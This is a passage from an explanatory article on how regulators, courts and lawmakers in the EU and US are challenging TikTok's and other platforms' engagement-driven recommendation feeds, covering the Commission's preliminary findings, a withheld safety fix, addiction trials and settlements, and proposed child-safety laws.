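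Two other articles place further duties on very large platforms. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including how the design of their recommenders contributes to those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and has used them twice in 2026 to challenge how TikTok's feed works.

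### The finding on addictive design

In February, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaches the Act. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), constantly rewarding users with new videos shifts their brains into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive behaviour. This is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues describe as the impulsive self taking over.

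The Commission also alleges that TikTok ignored important signs of compulsive use when it assessed its risks, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. Platforms usually count frequent opening as a success. Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta, for example, reported a rise in sessions per user as a benefit of their survey-trained ranking. Frequent opening could be a sign of either compulsive use or success, depending on the user, and a company that records only the number of visits can't tell which.

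The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. It considers TikTok's existing time limits too easy to dismiss, and says parental controls demand time and skill from parents. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues gives some support to the criticism of the time limits, since most participants couldn't override their limits immediately and cut their use.

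A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that the company would challenge them by every available means.

### The finding on "rabbit holes"

The second finding, on 6 November, concerned which videos the For You feed selects. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the feed shows users more of a type of content the more they interact with it. The European Commission argues that this can harm people, especially minors and vulnerable adults, when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. It alleges that TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor did enough to reduce it.

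Investigators studied some 20,000 videos and brought in psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in recommendation system design. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that they deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those in the "SkinnyTok" trend. A video about what somebody eats in a day may be harmless on its own but harmful when it is one of hundreds in a row. Moderators judge videos one at a time, so they can't solve this problem by removing the bad ones.

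TikTok uses "dispersion" models that are meant to break up runs of similar videos on sensitive themes. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that TikTok did not disclose in its 2025 risk report how much repetition it tolerates. TikTok rated the risk to users' well-being "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them. Its evidence for the lower rating included the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so the removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also counted how many people used its controls, but didn't measure how the controls changed their feeds.

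The Commission says that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "Not interested" button stops working after a while. According to the full press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), this is because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of users' choice to see less of something. The finding about the button partly fits the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, in which topics rejected with it came back in a third of runs once the account started watching them again. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, so outsiders can't check how large an effect it found.

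It wants TikTok to make four changes:

- rely more on users' explicit preferences
- stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommending videos
- make the controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly

TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

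Neither finding is a final decision. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. The Commission may then issue a non-compliance decision and fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The case could also end in a negotiated change. In December 2025 the Commission closed the advertising part of the same proceedings after TikTok made binding commitments.

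### What a feed would do without viewing time

The demand to drop viewing time is the closest any regulator has come to telling a platform what to optimise for. Dropping it would remove the reward for padded videos and for clips people keep watching against their better judgement, but the platform would have to replace viewing time with something else in the value formula.

In the first section's example, the street argument ranked above the bicycle repair only because people would watch it for longer. If watch time didn't count, both videos would score 2.4. The argument gets most of its points from comments and the repair gets most of its points from likes, so their order would depend on how TikTok weights those two. If TikTok gave comments more weight, the argument would rank first again, and TikTok would be repeating what Facebook did in 2018. To prevent this, the Commission would also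 have to insist on its other demand, that explicit preferences count for more.

Viewing time also reveals the tastes of people who rarely press a button. If the ban covered quick skips, someone who hates football might have to reject football videos manually. The ban could also hinder ranking by survey answers, because Meta's model predicts those answers partly from how long people are likely to watch. A narrower rule would let platforms use viewing time to predict what users would approve of, but not to raise a video's score directly. That rule would be harder to enforce, because regulators would have to examine how the models use the data.

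### The safety change TikTok withheld

An internal document that Bloomberg described in August 2026 shows that TikTok tested whether a safer feed reduced "stickiness", a measure of engagement that investors watch. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, TikTok changed its algorithm in 2021 to stop flooding users with harmful content, but kept about 10% of its American users, some 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year.

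The group on the old version included a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. It found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but didn't break its rules, and almost 10% broke them. The review can't establish what part the feed played in his death.

TikTok wrote the 14-page document in March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety. The document remains under court seal. Bell (2026) reported on 20 August, in *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment*, that American senators had demanded answers from the company about the experiment and the teenager's death. TikTok responded publicly to the Bloomberg report by saying that it is committed to user safety.

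Keeping some users on an old version is a standard technique, called a backtest or holdout, that platforms need to detect slow effects that short tests miss. TikTok also gave the safer version to 90% of American users without waiting to learn its full effect on engagement.

This test is hard to defend because TikTok already had reason to think the old feed was harmful, and the known purpose of the test was to measure engagement. In a medical trial, researchers measure patients' health and stop early if one group is clearly doing worse. A test of engagement gives no such warning, because it measures how much engagement the company loses with a safer feed but not how much the old feed harms users. Regulators could correct some of this by requiring platforms to measure signs of harm, such as minors' late-night use, in the same tests, and to set in advance the point at which they will stop.

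### The American trials and settlements

In the United States, most of the pressure has come from lawsuits. California has combined the claims in its state courts that social media harmed children's mental health into a single proceeding in Los Angeles, JCCP No. 5255. The court holds a few test trials, known as bellwethers, to help both sides judge what the other cases are worth. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reports that there are thousands of these other cases.

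TikTok settled with the plaintiff in the first case before the trial. The jury found against Meta and YouTube on 25 March 2026, a day after a verdict in a separate case in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Jurors concluded that the two companies had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. They awarded $6 million, and the judge later refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta settled the second case during jury selection on 30 October, leaving Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant.

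Meta can easily afford a $6 million verdict, but a thousand such verdicts would cost $6 billion. AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle the claims of 47 states. A month later, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million, days before a trial was due to begin.

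The Alabama settlement requires TikTok to do the following for teenagers in the state, among other things:

| Measure | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Option of a feed without personalisation | Which videos appear |
| Two-hour daily limit | How long teenagers can watch |
| No use between midnight and 6 a.m. | When they can watch |
| Prompts to pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes | Whether they carry on |

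Only the first of these measures affects what the feed selects, and only for teenagers who ask for it. The value formula behind the default feed can stay the same. Commission officials made a similar point, telling journalists that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

Damages give companies a strong reason to avoid harms that a plaintiff can prove in court, especially harms to children. They give companies much less reason to build a feed that a healthy 30-year-old would be glad to have used, because these juries have not been asked to consider an adult's wasted time as an injury. The trials may indirectly affect adults' feeds by making more people aware of the harm. In Banchio and colleagues' model, such awareness can improve the results of competition.

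### Laws aimed at children's feeds

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. California's definition covers, with some exceptions, any feed that selects posts using information provided by the user or linked to the user or their device. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block most of the California law at an early stage of a challenge by NetChoice, a technology trade group.

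These definitions target personalisation, whatever its purpose. A company would generally need a parent's consent to rank videos by a teenager's survey answers, just as it would to rank them by watch time. It would not need consent to show posts from celebrities the teenager follows in chronological order. The laws therefore give companies a reason to offer minors simpler feeds, but little reason to develop personalised ones that serve them better.

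The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, takes a more promising approach. It would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, a provision that officials say their TikTok investigation inspired. The provision's effect depends heavily on the word "solely". TikTok's engineers have already described a ranking formula that includes predicted survey answers, so the company could argue that it complies even if those answers rarely change the order of the videos.

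The proposal would also ban designs likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, such as endless feeds without meaningful breaks. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, notes that the proposal's design rules would apply unless the platform had established that a user was over 18. Adults who didn't want to prove their age might therefore get the children's version, and some might prefer it.

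A second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, followed on 11 November and covers consumers of every age. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Digital Fairness Act* that it would add an off switch for addictive features. It would also state explicitly that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). European consumer law forbids traders from distorting such decisions, so tricks that keep people scrolling could then count as unfair in the same way as tricks that get them to buy something. Both proposals still need approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

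### Regulators can choose a poor proxy too

Laws and settlements often limit screen time because it is easy to measure and explain to voters. Smalley (2026) reported in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that the KIDS Act would let 13- and 14-year-olds use social media only through accounts set up by a parent, for at most one hour a day. The limit would apply equally to guitar lessons and videos about dieting.

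A one-hour cap removes the platform's reward for keeping teenagers on the app for a second or third hour, when overuse is most likely. But the platform still earns money from the first hour, and it has no more reason than before to fill that hour with good content. Teenagers can also switch to another app when the hour is up, as many of the adults in John List's experiment did.

Rules about process can fail in a similar way. If the law requires controls, a company can supply ones that do little and report how many people have used them. Regulators would do better to test whether the controls work. They could limit how often a topic may reappear after a user rejects it, and check compliance with automated accounts like those of Kaplan and colleagues. Companies would then optimise for passing the test, but to pass this one they would have to show users less of what they had rejected, at least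 in the situations it covers.

### Is ranking a form of speech?

Platforms argue that ranking posts is like a newspaper editor's choice of what goes on the front page, which governments in most democracies can't overrule. The US Supreme Court partly agreed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The majority treated a platform's selection and ordering of other people's posts under its own content standards as expression that the First Amendment protects. It said it was not deciding whether feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online are also protected.

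If TikTok says that its feed simply gives people what their behaviour shows they want, it weakens its claim that the feed expresses the company's own views. But saying that the feed reflects its editorial judgement makes it harder for the company to deny responsibility for the results. Most feeds rank by predicted behaviour and also apply the platform's rules, so the courts may have to examine features one by one.

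European regulators have more freedom to act, but they face a similar objection. PPC Land (2026) reports that the American government has called the EU's platform rules censorship. Commission officials answer that the TikTok case isn't about removing content. But the November finding singles out lawful videos on particular subjects. Someone whose mother has just died may want to watch a run of videos about grief and find comfort in the people who post them. A system that spread those videos out to protect vulnerable users would make that comfort harder to find, and the creators would lose some of their audience.

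The objection is much weaker against a rule that makes platforms follow users' explicit requests, because such a rule treats every subject alike. The bereaved user could ask for more videos about grief and another user could ask for none, without an official having to decide which of them was right.
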